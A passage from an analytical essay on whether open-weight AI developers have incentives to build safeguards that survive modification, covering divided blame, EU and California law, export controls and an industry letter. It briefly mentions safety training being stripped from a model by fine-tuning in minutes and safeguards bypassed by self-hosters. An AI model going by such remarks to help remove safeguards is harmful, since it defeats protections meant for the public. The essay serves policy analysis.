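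Moonshot's silence is weak evidence, because the company could have been working on the fault without discussing it. But divided blame cannot explain the silence, because Mindgard tested an unmodified model and Moonshot had no fine-tuner to share the blame with. Moonshot more likely expected the criticism to do it very little harm.

### Whether the differences follow exposure to blame

The most famous American companies generally document more safety work than the others, which is consistent with fear for their reputations. But DeepSeek has been famous since early 2025, and Alibaba is one of China's largest companies. According to TechInformed, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires products above certain user or revenue thresholds to carry its branding, and this increases Moonshot's exposure to blame. If expected blame were the main influence on safety work, Moonshot should have taken more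 care as its name became more visible.

Other explanations fit at least as well. OpenAI already had risk thresholds, specialist staff and training software for its closed models, so the gpt-oss study cost it less than it would have cost a smaller company. American politicians and journalists can also demand answers more easily from American developers than from companies in Beijing. And Mistral released its unmoderated model in 2023, before anyone had published a test like OpenAI's.

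There are too few developers to separate these influences. The comparison also relies on what companies chose to publish, and a company that fears blame has more reason to publish its safety work.

### The case that divided blame removes the incentive

A base developer pays for safety before release, at a known cost. Any blame comes later and may fall on someone else. EleutherAI received almost none of the blame for the Chai chatbot, and Cursor nearly managed to hide that its model was built on Kimi. Developers can foresee this when they set their safety budgets.

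OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss spreads responsibility for safety by stating that other people will build systems on the model and "make and implement their own decisions" about keeping them safe. That is a fair description of open release, but it also makes it easier to say that a later harm was someone else's decision.

The strongest argument that divided blame does not weaken spending on durable safety is that the parties do not divide a fixed amount of blame. Volkswagen's fraud also hurt BMW and Mercedes-Benz, and Meta took nearly all the criticism in the United States over ChatBIT, although Chinese researchers had made it. A developer whose model has many derivatives can also be blamed many times, and its own public service puts its name directly at risk.

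The argument that divided blame weakens spending on durable safety is therefore most convincing for developers like EleutherAI, which have no consumer product and whose models reach the public under other companies' names. It is weaker for OpenAI, Google and Meta.

### The case that blame follows the famous name

Critics blame the original developer without first working out everyone's share. The headline on the Financial Times test named Meta and Google, and two senators held Meta responsible for the failings of Stanford's Alpaca. A famous developer might respond by making its models safer or by keeping them closed. Meta kept Muse Wonder private partly for security reasons, which fits the second response.

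However, developers have kept publishing weights despite such criticism. Two months after the Financial Times test, Meta and Google signed a letter defending open weights. Signing a letter commits a company to little, but Meta then released Muse Glimmer in August and Muse Spark Open in October. If the headline had badly worried Meta, it would probably not have released its most capable open-weight model within five months.

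Fame also attracts blame that safety spending could not have prevented. OpenAI took some of the criticism for Chai's chatbot, and Tristan Harris criticized Meta over anthrax despite its safety training. A famous company can expect criticism whether or not it has been careful, but it can make sure it has evidence of its care to show people. Fame therefore probably encourages testing and documentation more than durable safeguards.

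### Law and national security

The law could give developers a reason to make models safe that does not depend on news coverage. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the organisation that puts it on the European market. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

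Under the European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act, a modifier becomes responsible for its modification if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one that the Act treats as posing a systemic risk. The original developer keeps its own duties. The Commission called the threshold indicative, and the guidelines are not binding.

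OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, so a fine-tuner using the same chips would need more than 700,000 chip-hours to cross the threshold and become a provider. By contrast, the Financial Times needed less than ten minutes to strip the safety training from Llama 3.3. Cursor, however, said that only about a quarter of the computing for Composer 2 went into its Kimi base. Its own training would then have used about three times as much computing as the base, far above the threshold.

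The test therefore covers a company that substantially retrains a model, but not a person who only removes the safeguards. That person gains no duties as a model provider, and the test doesn't make the base developer answerable for what that person did. The Act does require providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, even if they publish the weights. It would be hard to do this properly without considering what fine-tuners could do. From August 2026, the Commission can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

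California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It does not make them liable for modified versions of their models. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required the original developer to take reasonable care over lightly modified copies, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

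In a Florida case, the mother of a teenager who had killed himself after using a Character.AI chatbot sued both the chatbot's maker and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims against Google, including one that it had supplied a component of the product and played a substantial part in integrating it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

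If other courts follow this reasoning, an open-weight developer that never deals with its fine-tuners would have a better defence than Google had. A developer that helped fine-tuners make their products safe might take on more legal risk than one that only published the weights.

National security measures can harm a developer far more than bad publicity. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). None of the five controversies over open-weight models caused a base developer any documented harm as severe as that.

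A government cannot switch off published weights, so it has to act before release or restrict something else, such as chips. The Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Such sanctions would do little for safety, because they would punish a laboratory for copying however good its safeguards were.

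LeMagIT's *Défense de l'IA open weight* (2026) reported that Dean Ball, who works on future strategy at OpenAI, opposed an outright ban on Chinese open-weight models but suggested that agencies could issue guidance vague enough to make regulated companies avoid them. That would hurt careful and careless Chinese developers equally, so it would give none of them a reason to improve.

An article in Just Security proposed testing standards for open and closed models, covering faults such as hidden backdoors and weak resistance to manipulation. Such standards would reward safer developers, but the US standards agency NIST can only issue them as non-binding guidelines.

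Law and policy seem to have influenced companies more than reputation has. But existing rules mostly affect what the largest developers do before release, and none requires safeguards that survive modification. Law and reputation are also connected, because legislators often act after a scandal.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the US government was considering restrictions. Technology companies responded with a letter that Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories on 24 July and more than 270 by 3 August. The signatories included Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, EleutherAI and Hugging Face.

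The signatories accepted that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argued that many outside researchers can find a public model's faults and develop safeguards, and wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They did not say who should be responsible when a modified version causes harm.

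Research on durable safety supports part of their argument, since outsiders needed open weights to discover that many defences were weaker than their developers had claimed. But finding a fault does not oblige anyone to pay for fixing it. If a modified version is hard to trace, the base model's developer is also unlikely to be blamed or sued when someone eventually demonstrates the harm.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign. In a reply published by Anthropic, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied wanting to ban open-weight models as a category. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but doubted that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worried that an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending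 against it would take years.

Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. His company, Anthropic, sells closed models and could benefit if open-weight rivals failed such tests. He rejected the accusation that he was protecting his business, and wrote that banning American companies from using open-weight models would not stop bad actors.

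Amodei's proposal has the better timing because it applies while the developer can still change the model. It would also make blame matter less, since a developer would have to pass the tests whether or not the public ever traced a derivative to it. But the tests would need to include malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI's did, or a model could pass with safeguards that someone removes the next day. Amodei also said effective testing would have to be global and include China, which neither reputation nor American law can guarantee.

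### The case that no incentive buys much

Even a developer that expected all the blame could not build refusals that withstand a determined fine-tuner, however much it spent. NIST (2026) found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 might resist manipulation by users better than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

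The payoff condition also depends on how well a safeguard works, which greater fear of blame would not improve. In the earlier invented example, a derivative without safety training had a 30% chance of causing a $200 million scandal. A safeguard that lowered the chance to 29% would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $2 million, even if the developer took all the blame.

A safeguard's quality depends partly on how much developers are willing to spend on improving it. Wallace and colleagues expect that safe open releases will need new methods as models become more capable. But when one company publishes a better method, its rivals can copy it for free, so each company has a reason to let another pay for the research.

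A developer can already filter dangerous biology out of its training data cheaply, although OpenAI's weaker version of this had no clear effect. It can also decide not to publish the weights. The technical objection is strong for refusals, but a developer that has not tried to filter its data or test an altered copy cannot use it as an excuse.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

Developers' adoption of cheap safety measures that work would be a good test of whether incentives or technology are holding them back. If weak technology is the main problem, developers should start filtering training data soon after researchers demonstrate an effective method, whereas if divided blame is the problem, many will neglect it even though it costs little. Researchers could record which new open-weight releases use such a filter, and check developers' claims by trying to teach each model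 the subject that was filtered out.

Researchers could test the effect of press attention by scoring every major release since 2023 for filtering, malicious fine-tuning tests and staged access. They could then compare how a developer's scores changed after a scandal with how scores changed at developers the press had ignored. They would also need to count models that companies kept closed, because a developer that fears a scandal may not release its weights.

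Researchers could isolate the effect of traceability more easily if a developer changed its licence. Meta did not apply its Llama naming rule to Muse Glimmer, which it released under Apache 2.0. This case alone would prove little, because Meta changed much else at the same time, but researchers could look for similar changes at other companies.

If the law drives safety work, developers should do noticeably more of it for models just above the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold than for models just below it. A company mainly worried about its reputation would have no reason to treat the two differently.

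The most direct evidence is in developers' private records. Budgets would show how much they spend on safeguards for their own services and how much on protecting the weights themselves. Release memos would show whether executives discussed blame for derivatives at all. Regulators can demand such records, and a lawsuit against a base developer could also bring them out in discovery.
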